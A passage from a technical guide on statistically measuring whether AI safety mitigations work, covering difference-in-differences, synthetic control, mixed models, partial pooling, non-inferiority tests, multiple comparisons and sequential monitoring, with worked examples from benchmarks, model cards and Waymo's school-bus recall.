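| B, launch in month 3 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

The mitigation prevented failures in all three region-months when it was active, 3.3 on average, but the two-way regression estimates its effect as exactly zero.

Goodman-Bacon explained the cause in 2021 by showing that the regression's estimate is a weighted average of simple difference-in-differences comparisons. The first compares the change in A from month 1 to month 2 with the change in B, which has no mitigation yet, and gives −2. The second compares the change in B from month 2 to month 3 with the change in A. Failures fell by 2 in B but by 4 in A, where the mitigation was still becoming more effective, so this comparison gives +2. The two comparisons have equal weight here, so the estimate is zero. If A had fallen to 2 in month 3, the estimate would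 have been positive, indicating that the mitigation caused harm.

The problem arises when regions that already have the mitigation serve as the comparison group while its effect is still changing. If the effect were immediate and constant, region A would be a valid comparison for region B even after the mitigation launched in A. The assumption of an immediate, constant effect often fails for AI safeguards, as it does in stepped-wedge trials.

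Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator, also published in 2021, avoids such comparisons. For every group of regions g that launched in the same period, and every later period t, it calculates

effect(g, t) = [change in group g from period g − 1 to t] − [the same change in regions still without the mitigation at t]

The analyst then averages these effects with weights that suit the question, such as traffic, or reports them by time since launch. In the example, the method gives −2 for A in month 2. It cannot estimate effects for month 3, because no untreated region is left by then. If there were a third region without the mitigation, steady at 10, the method would give the correct month 3 effects of −6 for A and −2 for B.

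A developer who plans to measure later effects should therefore introduce the mitigation last in at least one comparable region. The estimator still relies on the parallel-trends assumption, and it cannot make up for having few regions.

### Synthetic control

No single untreated region may resemble the treated one. *Synthetic control* builds a better match from a weighted average of several. If region 1 has the mitigation and regions j = 2, …, J + 1 do not, the method chooses weights wⱼ that are not negative and add up to 1, to minimise

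Σ over periods before launch of [ y₁(t) − Σⱼ wⱼ yⱼ(t) ]²

The estimated effect after the launch is the treated region's failure rate minus the weighted average of the untreated regions' rates. Suppose the treated region has 12 failures per 100,000 before the launch, and two untreated regions have 16 and 8. Weighting those two equally gives an average of 12, which matches the treated region. If their rates then fall to 12 and 7 after the launch, the weighted average falls to 9.5. If the treated region's rate falls to 7, the estimated effect is −2.5 failures per 100,000.

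The match is persuasive only if the synthetic region follows the treated one through many earlier periods, including its ups and downs, because matching a single number is easy. With many candidate regions and few periods, the weights can fit noise. The method also fails if the treated region had a higher failure rate than all the others, since no average of lower rates can equal it. This will be common because developers often launch a safeguard first where the problem is worst.

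A *placebo test* shows how large a gap can arise without any mitigation. The analyst repeats the whole procedure for each untreated region, as if it had received the mitigation on the same date, and compares the gap after the launch with the gap before it:

ratio = (mean squared gap after launch) / (mean squared gap before launch)

Dividing by the earlier gap stops poorly matched regions from dominating the comparison. The p-value is the share of all regions, including the treated one, whose ratio is at least as large as the treated region's. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller used this method in 2010 to study California's 1988 tobacco-control programme, with 38 other states for comparison. California had the largest ratio of the 39, so the p-value was 1/39, or 0.026.

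With nine untreated regions, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/10. It is also less trustworthy than the p-value from a randomised rollout, because the treated region was not chosen at random.

### Checks on the comparison

The analyst can start by graphing both groups before the launch. If the gap between them was already changing, the parallel trends assumption is doubtful. The analyst can also pretend that the launch happened several months earlier and estimate its "effect" using only data from before the actual launch. This estimate should be close to zero.

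Passing these tests is weak evidence when the data are noisy. Suppose the gap between two regions drifts by 0.25 per 100,000 a week in the mitigation's favour. Comparing 12 weeks on either side of the launch would produce a false effect of −3, the same as the estimate in the filter example. If the gap also varies randomly by about 2 from week to week, a significance test on the 12 earlier weeks would usually miss the drift. Evaluators should therefore report how much drift would explain the result, as well as whether the test detected any.

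Another check uses a metric that the mitigation should not affect. If malware requests fall by the same percentage as self-harm content after a self-harm filter is added, the likely cause is a change in users or in the judge. In Austin, violations by human drivers could be this metric, because the same cameras record them passing the same buses. A similar fall in their violations would point to fewer bus stops or weaker detection rather than better software. The public totals are too rough for this comparison. NewsNation's November report gives more than 6,700 citations for all drivers, and Fox 7 Austin's January report gives more than 7,000.

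Other changes close to the launch date are harder to rule out. Waymo's November release fixed the fault but also improved the cars' behaviour around school buses in other ways, so even a perfect comparison could measure only the effect of the whole release. Other cities cannot serve as untreated comparisons because Waymo updated all affected cars within the same 12 days. That includes Atlanta, whose schools recorded at least six violations between May and December, according to NewsNation's *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus incidents*. A developer should keep a dated log of every model, filter, policy and product change in every region, including those used for comparison.

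Changes in detection can be as large as the effect under study. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the first investigation in October 2025, lists a single incident, which NHTSA learned of from a media report. By December, NHTSA was asking Waymo for every complaint, field report and citation from the previous three years. Once schools, journalists and the company are looking for incidents, they are likely to record a larger share of new ones than of old ones. This could partly explain why most of the incidents NHTSA found came after the fix. Austin's own count is less vulnerable to this problem because all 519 of its buses have cameras, though people still decide which recordings count as violations.

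Delays in reporting have the opposite effect. On November 18, Austin ISD knew of 16 violations. Two days later it knew of 19, although the last had happened on November 14. An analysis soon after a launch will miss some of the latest failures and make the mitigation look better than it is. The developer can wait until late reports have stopped arriving, or, for both periods, count only failures reported within a fixed time after they happen, such as 14 days.

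## Combining results across versions, products and regions

A company's overall failure rate can rise even when a mitigation lowers the rate in every product. Suppose an assistant fails in 1% of chats and 4% of agent tasks, where it carries out work over many steps. If chats make up 80% of traffic, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.6%. A mitigation then cuts both rates by a fifth, to 0.8% and 3.2%, but over the same months agent tasks grow to half of all traffic, so the overall rate rises to 0.5 × 0.8% + 0.5 × 3.2% = 2.0%.

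*Standardisation* removes the shift in traffic by applying one fixed mix to both periods. If product k has failure rate p_k and weight w_k, and the weights add up to 1, the standardised rate is

Σ w_k p_k

With the old 80/20 mix, the new rate is 0.8 × 0.8% + 0.2 × 3.2% = 1.28%, which is a fifth lower than 1.6%.

### Choosing the reference mix

If the traffic mix had stayed the same, the mitigation would have reduced the rate by 0.32 percentage points. With the new mix, it reduces the rate by 0.5 points, to 2.0% from the 2.5% expected without it. The relative reduction is 20% in both cases because both products improved by the same proportion.

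When products respond differently, whether the mitigation seems to help can depend on the product mix chosen. For example, it might halve the failure rate in chats, from 1% to 0.5%, but raise it in agent tasks from 4% to 4.2%.

| Share of chats / agent tasks | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 1.60% | 1.24% | −22.5% |
| 50 / 50 | 2.50% | 2.35% | −6% |
| 10 / 90 | 3.70% | 3.83% | +3.5% |

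A developer should therefore choose the mix before seeing the results and publish the rate for each product so that others can apply their own weights.

The variance formula for stratified samples also applies to a standardised rate. With 10,000 independent conversations from each period, the fall from 1.6% to 1.28% has a standard error of 0.17 points and an interval from −0.65 to +0.01 points. So even a one-fifth reduction in both products could be due to chance at that sample size.

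Standardisation corrects only for shifts between the categories the developer defines. If people start giving agents riskier tasks, the agent failure rate will rise even with the mix held fixed. Finer categories help until some contain too few conversations. A fixed mix can also hide failures the mitigation causes. If a stricter chat filter drives people to the agent product, where failures are more common, the extra failures are part of the mitigation's effect, so the developer should report the unstandardised rate too.

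Test suites also have a mix of questions, and often nobody chose it. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which correctly answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging over all the questions gives 78%, while weighting the two subjects equally gives about 65%. The 13-point gap exists only because there were more reasoning questions.

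### A regression with versions, products and regions

With several versions, products and regions, separate rates for every combination soon become too noisy. A *mixed logistic model* estimates all the differences together. It works with the log-odds of failure, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + βM + γ(version) + δ(product) + u(prompt) + a(region) + b(region) × M

- M is 1 for answers given with the mitigation and 0 for the others.
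- α is the log-odds of failure without the mitigation, for a reference version and product, on a typical prompt in a typical region.
- β is the mitigation's effect in a typical region. Its exponential, e^β, is an odds ratio.
- γ and δ are *fixed effects*, a separate number for each version and each product.
- u is a *varying intercept*, the amount by which one prompt is more likely to cause failures than a typical prompt. The model assumes that these amounts follow a normal distribution around zero. For live data, a term for each user takes its place.
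- a is a varying intercept for each region's usual level of failures.
- b is the amount by which the mitigation's effect in one region differs from β. It follows a normal distribution with standard deviation t.

The regression can separate β from γ only if at least one version ran both with and without the mitigation. If a filter was introduced with a new model and every answer from that model passed through it, no regression can separate the filter's effect from the new model's.

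Leaving out b makes the standard error of β too small. Suppose there are eight regions with equal traffic, each region's effect has a standard error s of 1 percentage point, and the true effects have a spread t of 3 points. For G regions, the variance of the average effect is

(t² + s²) / G

which gives a standard error of 1.12 points. A model without b assumes that t is zero and reports √(1/8), or 0.35 points. More traffic would shrink the reported figure towards zero, while the correct one could never fall below 3/√8 = 1.06 points. The smaller figure is right only for a claim about the average over those eight regions, just as a fixed set of prompts needs a narrower interval than all prompts of that kind.

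### How the model relates to paired and clustered errors

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) connects mixed models with Miller's formulas for comparing two versions. Its linear regression treats a score as the sum of effects for the tested model, the question's subject and the question itself, plus noise. With only two models and no subject effect, the usual test of this regression gives the same result as the paired comparison.

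A similar link holds for clusters. If each subject has its own intercept with variance τ², any two questions on that subject have covariance τ². Summing this covariance over all pairs within each subject gives, on average, the extra term in Miller's clustered formula for a single score. The two methods can disagree if questions are much more alike in some subjects than in others, because the regression uses one τ² for all subjects.

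Mandujano Reyes tested six small open models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. When the analysis included an effect for the subject but not for the question, the standard error of a difference between two models was 1.57 points. Adding the question effect lowered it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from the paired formula. Omitting the question effect therefore lost the benefit of pairing and made the standard error larger, whereas omitting b makes the error look smaller than it is.

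The paper also presents the clustered formula for a *difference* as a special case of its regression, but this is true only if the regression includes another term. A subject's intercept is the same for both models, so it cancels in the subtraction and leaves the differences independent within each subject. To reproduce the clustered error, the regression must also let the gap between the models vary by subject, as b lets the mitigation's effect vary by region. This term can matter a great deal, as Kotawala's design effects on the same benchmark showed.

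### Effects on a given prompt and effects on average

*Generalised estimating equations* (GEE) estimate the average effect without modelling each prompt or region separately:

1. Write the average failure rate as a function of mitigation, version and product, leaving out u, a and b.
2. Guess how results within a cluster are correlated, for example equally for every pair.
3. Use that guess to weight the observations, and solve for the coefficients.
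4. Calculate the standard errors from the variation between whole clusters.

A wrong guess in step 2 reduces precision somewhat, but step 4 keeps the intervals valid when there are many clusters. Ordinary logistic regression with clustered standard errors is GEE with a guess of no correlation within clusters.

GEE and mixed models can give different odds ratios from the same data. Suppose half the prompts fail 1% of the time and the other half 50%, and a mitigation halves the odds on every prompt. The two rates fall to 0.5% and 33.3%, so the average falls from 25.5% to 16.9%. The odds ratio for any given prompt is 0.50, which is what a mixed model estimates. The odds ratio between the two averages is 0.59, which is what GEE estimates. If the log-odds have standard deviation σ across prompts, the two coefficients are related by roughly

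β(average) ≈ β(given prompt) / √(1 + 0.35σ²)

A developer who wants to know how many failures the mitigation prevents needs the average effect. The developer can also get this from a mixed model by predicting each prompt's failure rate with and without the mitigation, then averaging the predictions over the reference mix.

| Method | Odds ratio it estimates | Main assumptions | With few regions |
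|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed logistic model | For a given prompt, user or region | The varying terms follow a normal distribution and are unrelated to which answers had the mitigation | The spread t is poorly estimated and may come out as zero |
| GEE | Average over prompts, users or regions | The formula for the average rate is right, and clusters are independent | Standard errors tend to be too small |
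| Ordinary regression with clustered errors | Same as GEE | Same as GEE | Same as GEE |

With fewer than about 40 clusters, GEE and clustered standard errors need small-sample corrections or the wild cluster bootstrap described for comparisons of a few regions. Mixed models can fail less visibly. In an early version of one simulation, Mandujano Reyes fitted a mixed model to weakly clustered right-or-wrong answers, and the software estimated both random-effect variances as zero, which left an ordinary regression that ignored the clustering. Anyone who fits a mixed model should check the estimated variances and treat a zero from a handful of regions as missing information about how much regions vary.

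### NIST's mixed model

Keller and colleagues applied mixed logistic models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). The mixed models and a simple average gave similar estimates of performance on all questions like those in the test. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed models gave the narrowest intervals, followed by averaging repeated answers to each question, and then the simple average.

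NIST notes that the extra precision depends on more assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check. The assumption that each prompt has the same difficulty for every version is worth checking after a mitigation, because a filter that completely blocks one kind of request and does not affect the rest would violate it.

The model also separates variance between prompts from variance between answers to the same prompt. A group of language models averaged about 83% on both of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. In "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, scores varied more from question to question, but the models answered each question fairly consistently. In "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid, scores varied less between questions and answers to the same question varied more. Collecting repeated answers to each question would therefore improve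 precision more on "Formal Fallacies".

### Partial pooling

A region with little traffic has a noisy estimate of its own, and the average over all regions ignores whatever is special about it. *Partial pooling* combines the two in proportion to their precision. If a region's own estimate has standard error s and the true effects vary between regions with standard deviation t, the weight on the region's own estimate is

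t² / (t² + s²)

and the rest goes to the overall effect.

Suppose failures in one region changed by −10 points with a standard error of 6, the overall effect is −4, and t is 3. The weight is 9/(9 + 36) = 0.2, so the pooled estimate is

−4 + 0.2 × (−10 − (−4)) = −5.2

The pooled estimate has a standard error of t × √(1 − 0.2), or 2.7 points, less than half the original 6. A region with the same estimate of −10 but a standard error of 1 would have a weight of 0.9 and a pooled estimate of −9.4. Statisticians call this movement towards the overall effect *shrinkage*.

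The developer has to estimate t from the regional results, by taking the variance of the estimated effects and subtracting the average squared standard error. If six regional estimates have a variance of 25 and each has a standard error of 4, then t² = 25 − 16 = 9, so t = 3. But six regions are too few to estimate a variance precisely. The 95% interval for t runs from 0 to nearly 12, and over that range the pooled estimate for the region above would go from −4 to about −8.7. A report should show how the pooled results change with t.

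### HiBayES and the strength of the prior

HiBayES is the UK AI Security Institute's framework for partial pooling. The institute's *HiBayES* announcement gives cost as one reason for it, since solving a single agentic task can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens and evaluators must often work with little data. The framework nests questions within benchmarks, benchmarks within subjects and subjects within models, and estimates all levels at once. A Bayesian prior describes how large the differences at each level are likely to be.

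In the first demonstration, the 95% intervals were 44% to 49% on the coding questions and 83% to 85% on the reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated overall performance at about midway between the two subjects, with an interval wide enough to cover both. Luettgau and colleagues consider this better than the average over all questions, which the larger subject dominates. The HiBayES estimate avoids an accidental weighting, but weighting the subjects equally is also a choice. If 84% of real requests were reasoning questions, the average over all questions would be the better forecast.

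The second demonstration compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. GPT-4o was ahead on DS-1000, a coding test (47% to 53%, against 34% to 40% for Claude), and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions (80% to 83%, against 75% to 78%). Ordinary t-tests found the same two differences. They were unpaired, although both models had answered the same questions, so the comparison does not show how HiBayES performs against a paired analysis.

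The third used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 agent tasks, with about ten attempts per task in each setting. Most tasks either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, fitted these results better than a simple binomial model. More reasoning effort helped OpenAI's o3-mini at every difficulty level and o1 on all but the hard tasks.

The choice of prior matters more when data are scarce. In the first demonstration, the prior for the spread between subjects on the log-odds scale put 95% of its probability below 0.2, but the two subjects differed by about 1.8. The data from thousands of questions outweighed the prior, but 20 questions per subject might not have been enough. If the spread stayed at 0.1, the estimate for a subject with 20 questions and a success rate of 84% would put only 3% of the weight on that subject's own results. Luettgau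 and colleagues call these priors mildly informative, which was true with this much data. A safety team with a few dozen answers per region should also try a much wider prior and report both results.

Their rule for declaring two models equivalent is also unreliable. It applies when one model's interval lies inside the other's, which can happen just because one sample is small. Twelve failures in 20 answers give an interval of 39% to 78%, and 500 failures in 1,000 give 47% to 53%. These models would count as equivalent under the rule, although the data are consistent with a gap of more than 20 points.

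### Can pooling hide a failure?

A common objection to pooling is that it can make a failed mitigation look successful. Suppose failures rose by 2 points in one region, with a standard error of 3, while the overall effect was −4 and t was 3. The region's own estimate gets a weight of 0.5, so its pooled estimate is −1. A table of pooled results would show a small improvement even though the region's own data showed more failures.

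The usual reply is that the raw figure is misleading too. If the true effect were −4 in each of 20 regions and every estimate had a standard error of 3, the worst of the 20 estimates would average about +1.6. A developer who investigated every region with a positive estimate would mostly be investigating noise. Pooling corrects for this, and it changes a region's estimate less as data from that region accumulate. If more data reduced the region's standard error to 1 and the estimate stayed at +2, the pooled estimate would be +1.4.

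This reply is convincing for the typical region, because pooling reduces the average error over all regions. It is weaker for a region where a safeguard has failed, which is the region that matters most. Pooling treats errors in either direction as equally bad, but missing that failure may do far more harm than an unnecessary investigation. The normal distribution also makes very unusual regions implausible, so the model pulls the estimate for a real outlier too far towards the others.

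A developer can pool results and still look for failures. The pooled estimate of −1 has a standard error of 2.1, which implies a 32% chance that the mitigation had no benefit or did harm in that region. That probability is a better warning of failure than the sign of the estimate, and it may justify collecting more data there. Publishing the raw estimates beside the pooled ones lets others see how much pooling changed each region's estimate.

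Pooling also assumes that nothing known in advance sets a region apart. If the developer trained a filter on English and Spanish, results from other regions should not inform the estimate for a region where most people write in Thai. The analyst can either add a separate effect for unsupported languages to the model or analyze that region separately.

### Why one composite safety score is unreliable

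Results are harder to combine across benchmarks than across regions, because the benchmarks measure different things. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four benchmarks: BBQ (social bias), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), a pair of tests on when to refuse, and a test of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's stated views. The models answered directly and through three kinds of *scaffold*, software that organises a model's work into several steps. The study included 60,112 scored answers.

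The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately, and combines the answers. It lowered the pooled share of safe answers by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). The share fell by 19 points on TruthfulQA and 8 on BBQ, hardly changed on sycophancy, and rose by 7 to 8 on the refusal tests. TruthfulQA and BBQ have more questions than the other benchmarks, so they count for more in the pooled result. If each benchmark counted equally, the overall fall would be about 5 points.

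Averaging over models hid even more variation. On sycophancy, map-reduce raised the pooled share of safe answers by 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6's share fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. The pooled figure would therefore not help someone choose a scaffold for either model.

Gringras planned to use a mixed model but used logistic regression with clustered standard errors instead. The odds ratio of 0.64 for map-reduce therefore averages over test questions, and the odds ratio for a single question would probably be further from 1.

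Some of the effect comes from the test's format. Map-reduce usually removed the multiple-choice options from the parts of the question that the model answered separately. Restoring the options on two benchmarks recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none for Llama 4. A product change can therefore move a composite score by altering how the test works.

The models' rankings also depended on the benchmark. In a smaller experiment with five models and multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2 came last on bias, with 90.0% safe answers, and first on sycophancy, with 57.1%. When the models answered the sycophancy questions in their own words, Opus came first. These rankings are based on only 60 bias questions and 70 sycophancy questions, and in the main study, which had 500 sycophancy questions, Opus was ahead of GPT-5.2 even in multiple choice. The reversal between GPT-5.2 and Llama 4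 is better supported. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy far more often (42.5% against 11.0%), but the published totals imply that Llama 4 did much better on the refusal tests, at roughly 82% against 57%.

To measure how far a composite score reflects lasting differences between models, Gringras calculated a reliability coefficient. With four benchmarks and four ways of running each model, it has the form

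G = V(model) / [ V(model) + V(model × benchmark)/4 + V(model × scaffold)/4 + V(rest)/16 ]

where each V is a variance. G is near 1 if the same models do well everywhere, and near 0 if the order depends on which tests and scaffolds the evaluator happened to choose. The estimate was 0.25, mainly because models differed in which benchmarks they did well on. Twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise it only to about 0.5.

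This calculation uses only five models, and the 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.88, so the study does not prove that composite scores are worthless. The estimate also depends on which data are included. An earlier account, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, put G at exactly zero and described the rankings as reversing completely. Gringras later excluded 2,000 sycophancy answers from the wrong version of Gemini, which raised the estimate to 0.25. Leaving out the sycophancy test would raise it to 0.58.

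That exclusion also means the overall scores aren't directly comparable, which standardisation can fix. Gemini 3 Pro's 89.6% covers three benchmarks, while Opus's 85.2% also includes sycophancy, on which every model did badly. On the three benchmarks they share, Opus scored about 94%, so it leads Gemini by about 4 points instead of trailing by 4. Gringras warns that building most of the test software with Opus could have favoured that model, but the reversal comes only from the mix of benchmarks.

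## Deciding whether the mitigation worked and reporting the result

"The mitigation worked" can mean that the harm fell, that it fell by enough to matter, that nothing else got materially worse, or that the remaining failure rate is below a limit. Each claim needs its own test because data that support one may not support another.

In the earlier 400-prompt paired comparison, failures fell from 80 to 52, a drop of 7.0 percentage points with a standard error of 1.77. Suppose the developer had set three requirements in advance: a fall of at least 5 points in the failure rate, a rise of less than 0.5 points in refusals of harmless requests, and a remaining failure rate below 15%. On a separate set of harmless requests, refusals rose by 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.3.

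| Claim | What the data must show | Result | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm fell | The 95% interval for the change lies below zero | −10.5 to −3.5 | Yes |
| It fell by enough | The one-sided 95% bound for the change lies below −5 | −4.1 | No |
| Refusals did not get materially worse | The one-sided 95% bound for the rise lies below 0.5 | 0.9 | No |
| The remaining rate is below the limit | The one-sided 95% bound for the new rate lies below 15% | 16.0% | No |

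A one-sided 95% bound uses 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96, because only an error in one direction would make the claim wrong. The last row uses the Wilson formula with z = 1.645. If the judge that counts the failures makes mistakes, the developer must also adjust the bound for those mistakes.

A test that is too small to show that a mitigation reduced the failure rate can still show that the remaining rate is below a given limit. Kaur calculates that zero failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. That result would support a claim that the rate is below 1% for similar prompts, even though a test of that size would usually miss a drop from 1% to 0.5%.

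### Non-inferiority

The 0.4-point rise in refusals has a two-sided p-value of 0.18 and a 95% interval from −0.2 to +1.0. A report could truthfully say that refusals "did not change significantly", but the true rise could be almost a full point. A weak test also makes that statement easier to reach, since using fewer harmless requests makes a non-significant result more likely.

A *non-inferiority test* makes the developer show that any worsening is smaller than a margin Δ. For a metric where higher is worse, the developer can claim this only if

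estimated rise + 1.645 × SE < Δ

Here the left side is 0.4 + 1.645 × 0.3, or about 0.9, which exceeds the margin of 0.5. The test has shown neither that the mitigation is harmless to usefulness nor that it causes an unacceptable rise in refusals, so the developer needs more data. If the mitigation had no effect on refusals, a test with 2.2 times as many requests as this one would have an 80% chance of passing. If the true rise were 0.4 points, the same chance would require about 56 times as many requests as this one, because the true value would be so close to the margin.

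A statistically significant worsening can also be acceptable. If refusals rose by 0.2 points with a standard error of 0.05, the rise would be four standard errors from zero, but its upper bound of 0.28 would be well inside the margin.

Judge errors are more dangerous in a non-inferiority test than in a test for improvement. A judge with the same error rates for both versions shrinks the measured change, which makes it harder to show an improvement but easier to show "no material worsening". The developer should correct the change for judge errors before comparing it with the margin.

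In its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI says that results on tests with images generally improved and that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". Readers can't tell from this how large a regression is still consistent with the data. They could if OpenAI also reported an upper bound on the regression and a margin.

### Equivalence

Claiming that two versions perform similarly requires ruling out a material change in either direction. The standard method is *two one-sided tests*. One tests whether the change is below +Δ, and the other tests whether it is above −Δ. With each at the 5% level, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and +Δ. Running two tests does not raise the error rate above 5%, because both must succeed and the true change can't be outside both limits at once.

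The 90% interval for the rise in refusals is −0.1 to +0.9 points, which would establish equivalence with a margin of 1 point but not 0.5. Equivalence tests suit changes meant to leave behaviour unchanged, such as moving a model to new servers. For a companion metric like refusals, where a fall would be welcome, a non-inferiority test is appropriate.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) says that the model "performs similarly" to its predecessor on safety and tone. In its automated tests, policy violations in text rose by 1.17 percentage points and unjustified refusals by 0.84, while violations in the multilingual test fell by 0.48. The model card gives no equivalence margin. With a margin of 1 point, the text result could not establish equivalence, because the estimate exceeds the margin. With a margin of 1.5 points, it could do so only if its standard error were below 0.2 points.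 If both models failed on about 5% of prompts, an unpaired test would need about 24,000 prompts per model to reach that standard error.

### Justifying a margin

A margin should depend on how much harm a worsening would do. Suppose that a product receives 20,000 harmful requests and a million harmless borderline ones each month, and that test results carry over to real use. The smallest worthwhile improvement, 5 points, would prevent 1,000 harmful answers a month. If the developer would accept five needless refusals for each harmful answer prevented, the margin is 5,000 extra refusals, or 0.5% of the borderline requests.

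The five-to-one exchange rate is a value judgement, so the developer should set and publish it before seeing results. A margin chosen because the available sample could meet it is not justified by any such judgement.

Small increases within the margin can also add up. Ten successive releases could each pass with a true rise of 0.4 points and together raise refusals by 4 points. Comparing each release with a fixed older version as well as the previous one would reveal the cumulative rise.

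### Testing many metrics at once

A developer who checks three metrics in five products and eight regions runs 120 tests. If nothing changed, about six would still be significant at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 99.8%. If they were correlated, the average would still be six, but false alarms would tend to occur together.

The simplest remedy is to name one *primary metric* in advance and base the main claim on it alone. This keeps the full power of a single test, but it doesn't control the false positive rate for claims about any particular region or product.

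*Holm's method* limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, no matter how the tests are correlated. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/120, the next with 0.05/119, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg method holds it at 5% across 120 tests by finding the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/120, then treating the k smallest p-values as significant. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for common kinds of positive correlation.

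Suppose 14 of the 120 p-values are below 0.05. The six smallest are 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.0008, 0.0012, 0.0020 and 0.0024, and the other eight lie between 0.009 and 0.05.

| Method | Results declared significant | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14 | False alarms in each test separately |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 6 | The share of false alarms among the declared results |
| Holm | 2 | The chance of any false alarm |

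Correcting for multiple comparisons can change which differences are significant, even in large tests. Chandrahas compared published scores of nine models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and applied Holm's method to all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correction. Those gaps were 0.8 to 1.3 points, and an unpaired test of each alone would give a p-value of about 0.02 to 0.03. Chandrahas had only overall scores and so could not run a paired analysis, which might have separated more of the models.

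No correction for multiple testing is necessary when a release must pass all of several tests. If a release must be shown non-inferior at the 5% level on each of three companion metrics, the chance of passing one that is unacceptable on any of them is at most 5%. However, requiring a release to pass every test reduces power. If the tests are independent and each has 80% power, an acceptable release would pass all three only 51% of the time.

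### Searching for a region that got worse

Strict correction can be the wrong choice for finding local failures. Suppose that failures in one region truly rose by three standard errors. An uncorrected test would detect the rise 85% of the time, but a test at Holm's first threshold, about 3.5 standard errors, would detect it only 30% of the time. A false alarm takes an analyst some hours to investigate, while a missed failure leaves everyone in that region with a broken safeguard.

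A two-stage search handles this better. The developer first runs one-sided tests for deterioration at the 5% level, which produce about six false alarms in 120 tests if nothing changed. Repeating the flagged tests on fresh data reduces the false alarms to about 0.3 on average, while a real rise of three standard errors would be flagged both times 83% of the time. The second stage needs fresh data because results selected for being extreme tend to be less extreme when measured again (regression to the mean). Partial pooling can help rank the regions for investigation.

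The right method therefore depends on how a positive result will be used. The result needs correction if it will be used to announce that a filter works in a particular region, but usually not if it will only prompt a closer look at that region.

### Repeated looks at a live rollout

Checking results every week also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a mitigation does nothing, and the developer tests it at the 5% level at five equally spaced points, stopping at the first significant result. The chance of a false alarm is about 14%, and it approaches 100% as the number of tests grows without limit.

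*Alpha spending* treats the 5% as a budget and fixes in advance how much of it each look may use. The O'Brien-Fleming rule spends very little early on. With five looks, look k requires a difference of at least

2.04 × √(5/k) standard errors

| Look | Standard errors required | Equivalent p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 3.23 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 0.023 |
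| 5 | 2.04 | 0.041 |

A fall of 2.5 standard errors at the second look would not justify stopping under this rule, although it would be significant in an unadjusted test. The final threshold is only slightly stricter than the usual 1.96, so the early looks reduce the test's power only a little. A later extension by Lan and DeMets ties the amount of the allowed false-positive rate used so far to the share of the planned data collected, so the developer can change the dates of the looks.

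The rule for stopping a rollout because of harm can require less evidence than the rule for stopping because of benefit. Pocock's rule requires a change of 2.41 standard errors at each of five looks, so it would stop a rollout if failures rose by 2.5 standard errors at the second look. Under either rule, the estimate from a rollout that stopped early tends to exaggerate the effect, because rollouts stop early when the estimate is unusually large.

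A *confidence sequence* allows unlimited looks. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. For an average over n independent users, one version is

estimate ± SE × √( (1 + m/n) × ln( (1 + n/m) / 0.05² ) )

where the developer chooses m in advance to make the intervals narrowest near a particular sample size. The formula is exact for normal data with known variance and approximate otherwise. With m = 1,000, the multiplier on the standard error is 3.7 after 1,000 users, 3.0 after 10,000 and 3.3 after 100,000, compared with 1.96 for a single planned look. Matching the width of an ordinary interval at 10,000 users would take about 2.4 times as much data.

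### Setting error rates by their costs

The usual design allows 5% false alarms and 20% misses. If a real effect and no effect are equally likely beforehand, that makes sense when a false alarm is about four times as bad as a miss. For a change that might cause severe harm, a miss is worse than a false alarm. A one-sided test with 20% false alarms and 5% misses needs exactly as many prompts as one with 5% false alarms and 20% misses, so a developer can swap the two error rates without collecting more data.

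Costs also determine whether to keep an unproven safeguard. Let K be the cost of keeping one that does nothing, and M the cost of removing one that works. Keeping it has the lower expected cost if the probability that it works exceeds

K / (K + M)

If removing a safeguard that works would be nine times as harmful as keeping one that doesn't, the safeguard should stay whenever the probability that it works is above 10%, even if the measured improvement is far from statistically significant. The p-value is not this probability, which also depends on what the developer believed before the test.

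Still, K is rarely zero. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that detection systems tuned to catch more harmful behaviour often refuse harmless queries and slow down responses. A useless filter can also give false reassurance and delay a better fix. The Forum describes testing safeguards both individually and in combination, and the individual tests could identify a filter that contributes nothing.

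Kaur applies the same reasoning to releasing a model after a test with no failures. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and O the odds beforehand that the model is unsafe. The test must multiply those odds by no more than

τ = 1 / (L × O)

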